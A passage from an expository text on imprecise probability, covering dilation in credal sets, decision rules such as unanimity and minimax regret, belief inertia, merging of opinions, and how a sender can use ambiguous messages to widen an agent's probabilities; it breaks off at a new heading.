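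| Second function | 5/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 17/24 | 1/4 | 5/6 | 1/18 |

Before the evidence, the probability of A ranges from 0.25 to 0.625. After "not B" it ranges from about 0.06 to 0.92, which contains the old interval. After B it ranges from about 0.27 to 0.83, which does not contain the old interval because 0.27 is above 0.25, even though every correlation has the required sign. The lowest value after B comes from the first function, under which B lowers A's probability from 0.625 to 0.27. That drop is large, but it does not quite reach the old lower end, which comes from the second function. The exact condition is not met here, because S is about 0.44 for the first function and would have to be below 0.40.

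The two experts with γ = 0.03 are another counterexample, with simpler numbers. In both cases the proposed condition compares a member's new probability for A with that member's old one, whereas dilation compares it with the lowest old probability in the whole set. Nielsen and Stewart trace the error to a step in the proof that uses a member whose probability for A before the evidence is near L(A | B). The argument needs a member whose probability for A after learning B is near that value.

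In *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, Pedersen and Wheeler (2019) accept the counterexample and repair the theorem. They replace p(A) in the ratio S with L(A) when testing the lower end and with U(A) when testing the upper end. The repaired theorem holds for partitions of any size, but it comes close to restating the definition of dilation. The attempt to characterize dilation by the signs of ordinary correlations has therefore failed.

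They also point out that in the same example, learning whether A occurred does dilate B. The probability of B initially ranges from 0.25 to about 0.46. This range widens to 0.20–0.83 if A occurs and to about 0.06–0.89 if it does not. Correlation is symmetric, so a condition based only on its sign cannot determine which event dilates the other.

The error also affects a measure of dilation that they proposed in 2014. They had criticised an earlier measure, by Timothy Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, because it can be positive when there is no dilation, but their own measure has the same problem in Nielsen and Stewart's example.

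### Shape matters, size does not

Statisticians often build a credal set by starting with one probability function and adding others near it. Whether the set can dilate depends on how they define "near".

In a contamination set, the agent trusts its starting function P for a share 1 − ε of the total probability and knows nothing about the rest. The set contains (1 − ε)P + εQ for every probability function Q. Suppose ε is 0.1 and, under P, events A and B are independent and each has probability 1/2. The trusted part gives A probability 0.45, and the contamination adds anything from 0 to 0.1, so the interval for A is 0.45 to 0.55.

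After the agent observes B, the trusted part shrinks to 0.45, half of it on A. All 0.1 of the contamination may lie on B. If it is all on "B without A", the probability of A is 0.225/0.55, about 0.41. If it is all on "A and B", the probability is 0.325/0.55, about 0.59. By symmetry, the interval after "not B" is the same. The interval widens because either observation removes half of the trusted part but may remove none of the contamination, which raises the contamination's largest possible share from 10 to about 18 per cent.

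A total-variation set contains every probability function that differs from P by at most a fixed amount on any event. If that amount is 0.05, the probability of A again ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 before B is learned. After B is learned, the lowest probability of A is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, reached by moving 0.05 of probability from "A and B" to "B without A". The highest is 0.60. The interval widens slightly more than it does for the contamination set.

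A density-ratio set, which DeRobertis and Hartigan introduced in 1981, limits proportional rather than absolute changes to the probabilities in P. Each member is obtained by multiplying the probability P gives to each possibility by a weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The largest weight can be at most k times the smallest. With k = 11/9, the odds of A can range from 9:11 to 11:9, so its probability again ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. After B, the same limit applies to the remaining possibilities, and the interval does not change.

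| Set around P | A before the evidence | A after either observation |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε = 0.01 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.490 to 0.510 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Total variation, 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Density ratio, k = 11/9 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Density ratio, k = 9 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 |

According to Wasserman and Seidenfeld, whether a set of probabilities dilates depends on its shape rather than its size. The tiny contamination set with ε = 0.01 dilates, while the huge density-ratio set with k = 9 does not.

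A density-ratio set never dilates any event. Let o be the odds of A under P, and o′ the odds of A under P given B. Across the set, the odds of A range from o/k to ko before conditioning on B and from o′/k to ko′ afterwards. The new interval contains the old one only if o′ is at least o, to cover the upper end, and at most o, to cover the lower end. Then o′ equals o, and the two intervals are identical.

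The harder result is a converse about sets around the uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. Wasserman and Seidenfeld require the set to be closed and convex, to contain more than the uniform distribution, and to contain only distributions with bounded densities. They also require it to be symmetric, meaning that if it contains a density, it also contains every other density that takes the same values over regions of the same total length. They say that all the common neighbourhoods are symmetric. Under these conditions, the set is immune to dilation if and only if it is a density-ratio set for some k. The theorem does not cover an agent that is sure about some regions and unsure about others, which is the usual position of someone who knows a coin is fair and little else.

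Contamination sets do not dilate every event. Learning whether B is true dilates A exactly when the contamination ε is larger than all four of the quantities d/(P(A)P(not B)), d/(P(not A)P(B)), −d/(P(A)P(B)) and −d/(P(not A)P(not B)), where d is P(A and B) − P(A)P(B). If both events have probability 1/2, this reduces to ε > 4|d|. For example, if P then makes A 60 per cent likely after B and 40 per cent likely after "not B", d is 0.05, and dilation requires a contamination above 20 per cent. With a contamination of only 10 per cent, B moves the interval for A from 0.45–0.55 to 0.49–0.67, and "not B" moves it to 0.33–0.51.

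If A and B are independent under P, all four quantities are zero and any amount of contamination produces dilation. Every continuous distribution has such independent events, so every contamination set around a continuous distribution dilates some event. Wasserman and Seidenfeld write that B dilates A when the two are "sufficiently independent". Evidence is therefore most likely to cause dilation when it is nearly irrelevant under the agent's best model.

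### Noisy data

In the examples so far, the agent learns for certain that some event occurred. Statistical data are often related to a hypothesis only through a known chance of error, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld find that this limits dilation.

Suppose a treatment has an unknown success rate. An agent divides the possible rates into ten equal bands and gives each band probability 0.1, but has no view on how the probability is spread within a band. Learning whether the second decimal of the rate is even would widen the agent's probability for every band to the whole range from 0 to 1, because all or none of a band's probability might lie on rates with an even second decimal.

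Now suppose the agent sees only whether the treatment works on one patient. The probability that the rate is between 0.4 and 0.5 becomes 0.07–0.11 after a success and 0.09–0.13 after a failure. Both intervals contain 0.1, so this is mild dilation. Only the two middle bands are affected. The probability of the top band, for example, rises to at least 0.16 after a success. If the agent uses more, narrower bands, dilation still affects only the middle one or two, which cover less and less of the range.

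The difference is that a success is more probable at higher rates, whichever rates within a band are likely. For most bands, the agent therefore knows roughly whether a success supports the band. It does not know this for a band in the middle, because a success supports that band over lower rates but supports higher rates over that band.

### Adding a coin

Adding two coins can produce dilation whenever an agent's lower and upper probabilities for an event E differ and both lie strictly between 0 and 1 (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, Theorem 2.4). One coin is fair and the other has a suitable bias. Under every member of the credal set, the coins are independent of E and of each other. The result of the fair coin then dilates some event F.

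If the interval for E has 1/2 strictly inside it, the fair coin is enough to produce dilation. Let F be the event "E occurs if and only if the coin lands heads". F corresponds to the coin landing "Q" up in White's puzzle, so it has probability 1/2 under every member of the set. Here, though, the agent sees how the coin landed, and F is the event that dilates. After heads, F is equivalent to E, so it has the same probability as E. After tails, it is equivalent to "not E" and has that probability instead.

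If the probability of E runs from 0.3 to 0.6, the probability of F widens from exactly 1/2 to 0.3–0.6 after heads and to 0.4–0.7 after tails. In Pedersen and Wheeler's version, the probability of E runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and that of F widens to 0.1–0.9 after either heads or tails.

The agent knows that the coin is independent of E. But heads and F are positively correlated under members of the set that give E a probability above 1/2, and negatively correlated under members that give it a probability below 1/2. The set therefore crosses the surface of independence for heads and F whenever 1/2 lies strictly inside the interval for E.

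When the interval for E lies entirely above or below 1/2, the fair coin alone does not dilate F. If E's probability runs from 0.7 to 0.9, the probability of F becomes 0.7–0.9 after heads and 0.1–0.3 after tails, and neither interval contains 1/2. Adding the second coin makes dilation possible. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.625, and let G be the event that E occurs and this coin lands heads. The probability of G runs from 0.4375 to 0.5625, so the fair coin dilates "G occurs if and only if the fair coin lands heads". If the interval for E is below 1/2, "E occurs or the second coin lands heads" can replace G, given a suitable bias for the second coin.

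The dilation is never larger than the imprecision the agent began with, at least for events built in this way. If the agent's probability for E runs from 0.49 to 0.52, its probability for F will widen only to an interval of the same length. The theorem does not imply that probabilities dilate for the events the agent mainly cares about. F is contrived, although anyone with a coin can define such an event and offer a bet on it.

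An agent therefore cannot have all three of imprecise probabilities, exactly fair coins that are independent of everything else, and immunity to dilation. Density-ratio sets allow imprecision and immunity but rule out exactly fair coins. When k is above 1, every event that the starting function leaves uncertain has a range of probabilities, including heads on a coin that the agent has every reason to think fair. With k = 11/9, the probability of heads runs from 0.45 to 0.55. Under the unanimity rule, an agent with this set whose default is not to bet would refuse to risk 1 unit on heads for the chance to win 1.20, because at 0.45 the bet loses 0.01 on average. It would refuse the same bet on tails.

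## From a wider set to no action

A wider set of probabilities stops an agent from acting only if the set now includes at least one probability under which the planned action does not beat the default. Whether it does depends on the lower end of the new interval and on how much the agent could gain or lose by acting.

### The acceptance threshold

Suppose an action gains g if event A occurs and loses l if it does not, while the default is worth 0 either way. If A has probability p, the action's expected value is pg − (1 − p)l, or p(g + l) − l. This is positive exactly when p is above the acceptance threshold, l/(g + l). Because the expected value rises with p, the decision under the unanimity rule depends on the member that gives A the lowest probability, and the upper probability of A has no effect. For a closed set, the agent acts only if L(A) > l/(g + l).

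Let g be 1 and l be 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. An agent whose probability for A is exactly 1/2 expects to gain 0.25, so it acts. Suppose an observation then dilates its probability for A to the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. The action's expected value now ranges from −0.2 to 0.7, so the agent keeps its default. Walley's two tosses produce this interval, whichever way the second toss lands, if the agent knows only that the probability t of two heads is between 0.1 and 0.4. The agent would bet on the first toss if it didn't look at the second, and it knows before looking that it will refuse the bet afterwards.

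Milder dilation does not stop this action. The contamination set that widened to 0.41–0.59 still has its lower end above 1/3, so the agent goes ahead. In the two-toss example, the probability of heads on the first toss becomes 2t or 1 − 2t, depending on how the second toss lands. To stop the action in both cases, the credal set must reach down to t = 1/6 and up to t = 1/3. The tosses are independent at t = 1/4, and the interval extends twice as far from 1/2 as the extreme values of t lie from 1/4. In 1994, Timothy Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman found a similar relationship in a wide variety of statistical models, where the extent of dilation depends on how far certain key members of the set are from making the observation and the event independent.

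The formula also shows how bad the default must be before the agent acts. If staying put loses c whatever happens, the action gains 1 + c relative to the default when it succeeds and loses 0.5 − c when it fails, so the threshold falls to (0.5 − c)/1.5. With a lower probability of 0.2, the agent acts only when c is above 0.2. If the lower probability is 0, c must be above 0.5, where even a failed action is better than the default.

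### The same interval under other rules

At a probability of exactly 1/2, all five rules for choosing with sets of probabilities recommend this action. At 0.2 to 0.8 they disagree.

| Rule | Choice at 0.2 to 0.8 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Keeps the default | Acting is worse under members that give A less than 1/3 |
| Worst-case | Refrains | The lowest expected value is −0.2 for acting and 0 for refraining |
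| Maximality | Permits both | Neither option is better under every member |
| E-admissibility | Permits both | Each option is best under some member |
| Minimax regret | Acts | The largest average regret is 0.4 for acting and 0.8 for refraining |

The regret figures come from comparing payoffs state by state. An agent that acts regrets 0.5 if A fails, which has probability at most 0.8. An agent that refrains regrets the missed gain of 1 if A occurs, which also has probability at most 0.8. Another version of the rule measures how far an option's expected value can fall below that of the better option under any member of the set. This shortfall is at most 0.2 for acting and 0.7 for refraining, so both versions recommend acting. Under the second version, the agent acts whenever the midpoint of its interval is above the threshold. Regret doesn't always favour action, since both versions recommend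 refraining when the interval is 0.1 to 0.4.

The unanimity and worst-case rules agree here only because the default is safe. If the action were already under way and stopping guaranteed a payoff of 0, a worst-case agent would stop, but Bewley's agent, which follows the unanimity rule, would continue. Widening the set of probabilities keeps Bewley's agent doing whatever it was already doing, even if that is the risky option.

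When maximality or E-admissibility permits both acting and refraining, the agent needs some other way to choose. If it defaults to the status quo, it behaves like Bewley's agent. If it follows Levi's suggestion and uses security against bad outcomes as a further test, it refrains. If it picks at random, it sometimes acts.

Widening therefore causes paralysis only if the agent's rule privileges the default and the action's threshold lies inside the new interval. An action with a threshold of 0.1 is still acceptable after the interval widens to 0.2–0.8. One with a threshold of 0.9 fails under every probability in the set, so refusing it is ordinary prudence. An agent that started at exactly 1/2 would already have refused any action with a threshold above 1/2. The widening changes its choice only for actions with thresholds from 0.2 up to 1/2, which were worth taking by a modest margin.

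Dilation that isn't strict may prevent the action after some observations but not others. For example, the agent may know that the second toss is at least as likely to match the first as to differ from it. It then acts after seeing heads, when its interval for heads on the second toss is 1/2 to 1, but not after seeing tails, when that interval is 0 to 1/2.

### Evidence that arrives later

An agent that has stopped may start again when it learns more. Suppose the evidence is k times as probable if A is true as if A is false, and this likelihood ratio k is the same for every member of the credal set. Updating each member then multiplies its odds for A, p/(1 − p), by k. The interval from 0.2 to 0.8 runs from 1/4 to 4 in odds, and the threshold probability of 1/3 corresponds to odds of 1/2. For the lower end to pass the threshold, k/4 must be above 1/2, so the agent needs evidence with k above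 2. For other actions, k must exceed l(1 − L(A))/(g × L(A)).

| Likelihood ratio of the new evidence (k) | New interval for A | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 to 0.98 | Acts |
| 3 | 0.43 to 0.92 | Acts |
| 1.5 | 0.27 to 0.86 | Keeps the default, members divided |
| 1/3 | 0.08 to 0.57 | Keeps the default, members divided |
| 1/10 | 0.02 to 0.29 | Keeps the default, members agree |

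The agent can act again once the lowest probability of A in its set exceeds 1/3, even if the probabilities in the set still differ. For any value of k, the upper odds remain 16 times the lower odds, and the interval gets shorter only as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. Enough weak evidence for A can raise the lowest probability above 1/3. For example, four independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, have a combined ratio of about 2.07.

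The smaller the lower probability, the stronger the evidence must be. If the lower probability is 0.01, k has to be above 49.5, and if it is 0.001, k has to be about 500. If it is 0, no finite k is enough, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

This matters for the original two-toss example, which leaves the agent with the interval from 0 to 1 for the first toss. If a witness who is right nine times in ten then reports that the first toss landed heads, the likelihood ratio is 9, but the interval is still 0 to 1. Only a report from a witness who could not be wrong would narrow it. The result is the same if the witness speaks first. The agent then has an exact probability of 0.9 for heads and is willing to bet on it, but seeing the second toss widens that probability to the interval from 0 to 1.

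### Belief inertia

An agent suffers from belief inertia when its credal set is so wide that further evidence does not narrow it. Inertia in Bewley's theory is different because it concerns choice, and an agent can stay at its default while its beliefs change a great deal.

The standard example is a coin of unknown bias, with a credal set that contains every distribution over the possible biases. Suppose the agent sees 1,000 tosses, of which 500 land heads. Vallinder explains in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that each member of the set moves towards 1/2, but the interval for heads on the next toss is still 0 to 1. For any finite record and any value between 0 and 1, the set contains a prior strong enough to give that value after updating on the record.

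James Joyce accepts this result because he thinks someone who knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how the tosses should change their mind. He mentions that those who disagree could exclude members that start too close to 0 or 1 and members that rule out whole ranges of biases. Vallinder proves that this does not restore learning. Suppose every member starts between 0.1 and 0.9. One of them may start at 0.15 and change as slowly as if it were based on 6,000 earlier tosses. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, its probability is (900 + 500)/7,000, or 0.2. Similar members can end anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so the agent's interval never becomes narrower than it was at the start.

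Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, concludes that stubborn members of the set cause the problem, not extreme ones. In Bradley's model, each member assigns heads a starting probability γ with stubbornness λ, which works like a number of imaginary earlier tosses. After h heads in n tosses, its probability for heads is (γλ + h)/(λ + n). If λ has no upper limit, the interval for heads stays at 0 to 1. If the agent excludes members with λ above some maximum M, the interval runs from h/(n + M) to (h + M)/(n + M) and closes in on the coin's true chance of heads as the tosses accumulate.

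With such a limit, we can calculate how long paralysis lasts. Suppose the agent can take the action with the 1/3 threshold, where the relevant event is the next toss landing heads, and h of the 2h tosses so far have landed heads. The lower probability h/(2h + M) is above 1/3 exactly when h is above M. If M is 10, the agent acts after 22 tosses, and if M is 100, after 202.

Vallinder suggests a different restriction, but by Vallinder's own theorem it fails too. It requires that neither parameter of a beta distribution (one of a standard family of distributions over biases) be more than a fixed multiple of the other. Vallinder says this makes learning possible, but it limits only the starting probability γ and still admits members of any stubbornness.

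It is harder to justify limiting stubbornness. If an agent's credal set must contain every function compatible with its evidence, as Joyce holds, the agent needs a reason to exclude the stubborn ones, and an agent with no evidence has no such reason. Vallinder argues that such an agent begins with the widest possible interval for every proposition that could be either true or false, so inertia is not confined to odd coins. Vallinder concludes that avoiding inertia requires letting agents choose their starting set partly as a matter of opinion, which gives up much of the advantage that sets were supposed to have over single probabilities. Bradley would let M represent how much risk of error the agent accepts. This seems reasonable for an agent that has to act, though it means that evidence alone does not determine the set.

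Limiting stubbornness works only if the agent observes the tosses without error. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) studies Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which for a coin fixes λ and lets γ take any value strictly between 0 and 1. It proves that if every outcome has some chance, however small, of being recorded as any other, the interval for the next outcome stays at 0 to 1 whatever the data. With λ = 10, 500 heads in 1,000 perfectly observed tosses give an interval from 0.495 to 0.505, but if each toss has a one-in-a-million chance of being recorded wrongly, the interval is still 0 to 1.

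The difference comes from members of the set that assign a probability close to 1 to the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. A single tail refutes that hypothesis if the record is infallible, but if the record can be wrong, even 500 tails have a positive probability under it, as 500 mistakes. That probability is minute, but the set always contains a member that gives the hypothesis a high enough starting probability to outweigh it. Extreme starting probabilities, which Bradley finds harmless, are therefore harmful when observation is fallible. A statistician with a single prior could safely ignore an error rate of one in a million, but Piatti and colleagues warn that this is not safe with a set of priors. They recommend starting from beliefs that are weak, but not as weak as these.

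Another proposal, in Hibshman and Weninger's *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021), gives the agent confidences about its own confidences, so that evidence can favour some members of the set over others. They conjecture, with support from finite simulations, that at the highest levels these confidences approach a uniform distribution over the original set. An agent that averaged the set's members using this distribution would have a single probability for heads, so the proposal would end inertia by removing the imprecision.

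### When opinions merge

Many credal sets do narrow in the long run. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who update on the same growing body of evidence will, with probability 1, come to agree. They measured disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the two people's probabilities for any event. Their main condition is absolute continuity, which requires that any event with probability zero for one person also has probability zero for the other. In 1990 Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld extended the result to credal sets that consist of all mixtures of finitely many probability functions and whose members all meet this condition with respect to one another.

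A panel of five experts and all the compromises between them can satisfy these conditions, because enough evidence will persuade even the most stubborn of the five. Sets with belief inertia fail the conditions because there is no limit on how much evidence a member may need. However much evidence the agent has, some members need more. Each member would converge on the truth as evidence accumulates, but at no point are all of them close to it.

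*Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) shows that ambiguity fades if the evidence comes to support a set of models that all make the same predictions, even if the agent never finds the truth. For example, several theories of why a machine breaks down may survive without causing paralysis, as long as they agree on how often it will break down.

Merging theorems describe the limit but not how soon an agent will reach it, and an opportunity to act may have passed by then. The theorems also assume that relevant evidence keeps coming. If the agent learns nothing more about the first toss, its interval for that toss will not change.

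For some sets of priors, more data makes dilation worse. Suppose a statistician takes measurements with a normally distributed error and reports a 95 per cent confidence interval. The method used to calculate the interval captures the true value 95 per cent of the time, so before the data arrive, every prior gives a probability of 0.95 that the interval will contain the true value. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, drawing on work by Pericchi and Walley, show that for a contamination set of priors this probability dilates, however large the sample.

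The lower probability that the interval contains the true value can fall as the sample grows, because the contamination can put all its probability on a single value just outside the interval. That value fits the data about 15 per cent as well as the best-fitting value does, whatever the sample size. The starting prior spreads its probability over many values, and more of them fit the data poorly as the sample grows, so the contamination takes a growing share of the updated probability. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the starting prior is uniform over a range of width 10, and the contamination is 10 per cent. The lower probability is then about 0.58 after 100 measurements, 0.13 after 10,000 and 0.01 after a million, while the upper probability stays close to 1. An agent that required a lower probability of at least 1/3 would act after 100 measurements but not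 after 10,000 or a million.

Wider confidence intervals solve the problem. Herron and his co-authors show that there is no dilation in the limit if the intervals shrink in proportion to √(log n/n), where n is the number of measurements, which is slightly slower than the usual 1/√n. In this example, an interval about three times the usual width has a lower probability above 0.999 after 10,000 measurements. The merging theorems do not apply to the contamination set because it includes priors that concentrate on a single value, to which the starting prior gives probability zero.

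### Dilation and distention

Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, object that dilation is not the opposite of merging, though writers on dilation often present it that way. Dilation widens the interval for one event, whereas merging reduces the largest disagreement between members of the set about any event. They introduce the term distention for the case in which this largest disagreement grows whatever the agent observes.

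Dilation can occur without distention, which is an increase in the largest disagreement between members of the set about any event. Suppose a fair coin toss dilates "E occurs if and only if the coin lands heads" from exactly 1/2 to 0.1–0.9. The members already disagreed by 0.8 about E before the toss. Afterwards they also disagree by 0.8 about the dilated event, and by no more than that about any event. But if an agent's only opportunity was a bet on the dilated event, the bet was acceptable before the toss and is not acceptable after it.

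Distention can also occur without dilation. Stewart and Nielsen's example has four possibilities. One member of the set assigns them probabilities of 10, 20, 10 and 60 per cent, and the other assigns 10, 10, 20 and 60 per cent. The members differ by at most 10 percentage points on any event. If the agent learns that one of the first two possibilities is true, the largest difference rises to about 16.7 points, and if it learns that one of the last two is true, to about 10.7. No event dilates, and no event's lower probability falls in both cases, so the evidence is not sure to block any bet on a single event.

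Distention matters more to a group that must agree on a range of questions before it acts. If the two members are people on a committee that proceeds only when they are within 10.5 points of each other on everything, either observation prevents the committee from acting. Stewart and Nielsen point out that a "devious experimenter" could exploit this by choosing an experiment that increases the group's disagreement whatever the result. The merging theorem may still apply to the group, in which case the obstruction is temporary.

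### Repeated evidence of doubtful quality

The calculation in odds assumed that each observation has the same likelihood ratio for every member of the set. When the agent knows that ratio only as a range, the lower odds are multiplied by the bottom of the range and the upper odds by the top. If each observation has a ratio between 1.2 and 3, four observations are enough to let the agent act again at the 1/3 threshold. But if the ratio is between 0.9 and 1.5, five observations widen the interval from 0.2–0.8 to about 0.13–0.97. Evidence that probably supports A then makes it harder for the agent to act on A, because each observation may count slightly against A and the agent has to allow for that.

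Ambiguity may never disappear in this kind of learning. Epstein and Schneider, in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, find that ambiguous signals prevent it from vanishing in the limit and can make an agent's confidence fall as well as rise along the way. Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025), in *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, study an agent that estimates a quantity from sources of uncertain precision. Under member-by-member updating, each probability in the agent's set concentrates on a single value, but together these values fill an interval.

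Suppose half of a very long series of readings are 1 and half are −1, and each reading should get a weight between 1 and 4. A member of the set that gives the high readings a weight of 4 and the low ones a weight of 1 has an estimate of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Another member, with the weights reversed, has an estimate of −0.6. Further readings in the same proportion make both members more certain without bringing their estimates closer together. The range of probabilities that the quantity is positive therefore approaches the full range from 0 to 1, and a large amount of data leaves an agent unable to act if its action pays off only when the quantity is positive. *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (2023) shows that the ambiguity disappears if the agent relies on the plain average of the readings, provided that all the sources are centred on the true value.

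A credal set can converge without its members moving closer together. In *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2026) find no general guarantee that repeated Bayesian updating draws a set's members closer. They do show convergence for some systems that change over time according to imprecisely known chances. In these systems, every starting credal set approaches the same final set at an exponential rate, but that final set can be wide.

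A simple example is a machine that is either working or broken. Each day a working machine breaks down with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and a broken one is repaired with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If an agent knows nothing about the machine's present state, its probability that the machine is working today ranges from 0 to 1. The interval is 0.2 to 0.9 for tomorrow, 0.3 to 0.85 for the day after, and 0.35 to 0.825 for the third day. If an action depends on the machine working and has a threshold of 1/3, the agent would therefore refuse it today but accept it for three days from now, even though it learns nothing in between. For later days the interval approaches 0.4 to 0.8. If the probability of repair could be as low as 0.1, the interval would approach 0.25 to 0.8, and the agent would refuse the action for every future day.

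## How a sender can bring the widening about

A sender is a person or organisation that profits from an agent's default and may try to make the agent's probabilities widen. Suppose a buyer gives a probability of 0.9 that a new supplier would be reliable, and will leave its present supplier only if that probability is above 0.6. The present supplier is the sender. It can't state falsehoods, but it has some control over what the buyer learns. What it needs to do depends on whether it chooses before or after it knows the facts.

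### Choosing a fact and choosing a source

A sender who has already seen all the evidence can keep the buyer from switching suppliers by choosing one true fact to show it, even if the buyer's probabilities are precise. Suppose the new supplier has had ten customers, each with a 10 per cent chance of having a complaint if the supplier is reliable and a 70 per cent chance if it is not. Seeing one complaint divides the buyer's odds that the new supplier is reliable by seven, from 9 to about 1.29. The buyer's probability that it is reliable falls to 0.56, so the buyer stays with its present supplier. Even if the new supplier is reliable, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten customers has a complaint for the sender to show. With thirty customers, the chance is 96 per cent.

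This works only if the buyer takes the complaint at face value. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, stress that being told something can give different information from the fact that it is true. If the buyer knows that the sender went looking for a complaint, it learns only that at least one of ten customers had one. That is 65 per cent likely for a reliable supplier and almost certain for an unreliable one, so the buyer's probability that the supplier is reliable falls only to 0.85, and the buyer switches.

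Now suppose the sender has to choose a source of information in advance, such as an audit, and the buyer will see whatever the audit finds. The sender is then in a much weaker position against an agent with a single probability. The agent's probability before the audit has to be an average of its possible probabilities afterwards, which *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) calls the "martingale property". An audit that might discourage the buyer must therefore also be one that might encourage it.

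The same averaging limits how often the sender can succeed. Let p be the buyer's initial probability that the new supplier is reliable, t its threshold, and m the probability that it stays put. The buyer stays put only if its final probability is at most t, and otherwise that probability is at most 1. So p can be at most mt + (1 − m), which means m can be at most (1 − p)/(1 − t). Here that is 0.1/0.4, or one time in four. The sender can reach this limit with an audit that always reports a problem if the new supplier is unreliable and reports one a sixth of the time if it is reliable. A reported problem then lowers the buyer's probability to exactly 0.6.

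To stop the buyer from acting every time, the sender needs a source that brings the buyer's lower probability down to the threshold after every possible result. If the buyer starts with an exact probability and the source has two possible results, this requires dilation, because any member of the credal set that lowers its probability after one result raises it after the other. If the source has more than two results, or the buyer's probability is imprecise from the start, the sender needs only a condition slightly weaker than dilation, because the upper probability does not matter to the sender.

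### A message of unknown reliability

A sender can produce dilation with an ambiguous message, one whose reliability or selection rule the agent knows only as a set of probabilities. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, built a simple one for the laboratory. A computer draws a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. It also draws a chip from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, but participants are not told the proportion. If the chip is one colour, the computer reports the ball's true colour, and if the chip is the other colour, it reports the wrong one.

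In their illustration, the chance that the report is right lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability that the ball is red then widens from 1/2 to the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, whichever colour the computer reports. Walley's two tosses work the same way, with the second toss as the message.

The following formulas, for other probabilities and thresholds, come directly from Bayes' rule, not from a published source. Suppose a source says either "A" or "not A" and is right with probability a, whether A is true or false. The message "A" multiplies the agent's odds for A by a/(1 − a), and "not A" multiplies them by (1 − a)/a. If a can be anything from 1 − r to r, both multipliers range from (1 − r)/r to r/(1 − r), so the agent's interval for A is the same after either message. Its lower end comes from the lowest accuracy, a = 1 − r, after "A" and from the highest, a = r, after "not A".

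With r = 0.8, the lower odds shrink to a quarter of their original value, so an agent that starts at 1/2 ends with a lower probability of 0.2. The buyer's odds of 9 become a range from 2.25 to 36, which widens its probability from 0.9 to about 0.69–0.97. The buyer still switches, because 0.69 is above 0.6.

The message stops the agent if it brings the lower odds down to the odds at the threshold, t/(1 − t). This happens when

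r/(1 − r) ≥ [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − t)/t].

The right-hand side is the agent's margin, which is its odds divided by the odds at the threshold. The buyer's margin is 9 × 0.4/0.6 = 6, so r must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

| Probability of A (p) | Threshold (t) | Margin | Smallest r that stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.56 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.86 |
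| 0.9 | 1/3 | 18 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 66 | 0.985 |

If the agent's probability for A is an interval, and its credal set pairs every probability in that interval with every accuracy, the lower probability replaces p.

A sender can easily stop an agent that was acting on a narrow margin. To stop the buyer, it needs a source that the buyer thinks might be wrong six times out of seven, and few people would think that of an auditor. But a message can also mislead because nobody knows how to read it. *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2020) gives the example of a sender who commits to revealing the truth perfectly without specifying which message stands for which state of the world. An agent that sees a green light without knowing whether green means "reliable" or "unreliable" has to allow for an accuracy of 0 as well as 1, so its interval becomes 0 to 1.

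A message can widen the probability without being in code. In an example from Gong and Meng's *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter a clinical trial, where one is randomly assigned treatment I and the other treatment II. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is 1/2. Once the agent learns which treatment Tang received, that probability ranges from 0 to 1, because the agent does not know which treatment is better. The report of Tang's treatment is honest and complete, so "accuracy" in the formula has to mean the connection between the message and the event, not the sender's honesty.

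To stop the buyer whichever message arrives, the sender needs a source whose accuracy, for all the buyer knows, could be as low as 1/7 or as high as 6/7. The low value is needed to stop the buyer after the message "A", and the high value to stop it after "not A". If the buyer knows that the source is at least as good as a coin toss, no probability in its credal set falls after "A", and the buyer switches.

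An example from Epstein and Halevy shows that a source of unknown strength that never misleads can still be of some use to the sender. An urn holds nine balls of one colour and one of another, and a fair coin decides whether red or black is in the majority. A second urn holds ten balls of the same colours as the first, plus N more of each colour, where N is either 0 or 45. Someone draws a ball from the second urn. If it is red, the probability of drawing red from the first urn is 0.82 if N is 0 but only 0.53 if N is 45. If it is black, the probability is 0.18 or 0.47. The probability before the draw was 1/2, which lies outside both ranges, so there is no dilation.

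But suppose an agent will bet on red only if its lower probability is above 0.6. It starts at 1/2 and does not bet. If it knew that N was 0, it would bet after seeing a red ball. Since it doesn't know N, its lower probability rises only to 0.53, and it still does not bet. Doubt about the strength of a source can therefore keep good news from moving an agent off its default, but it can't turn the good news into a reason to stay. Epstein and Schneider (2008), in *Ambiguity, Information Quality, and Asset Pricing*, find a similar asymmetry among investors who dislike ambiguity. These investors react more strongly to bad news than to good because they assume the worst about the quality of each.

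### Many doubtful sources

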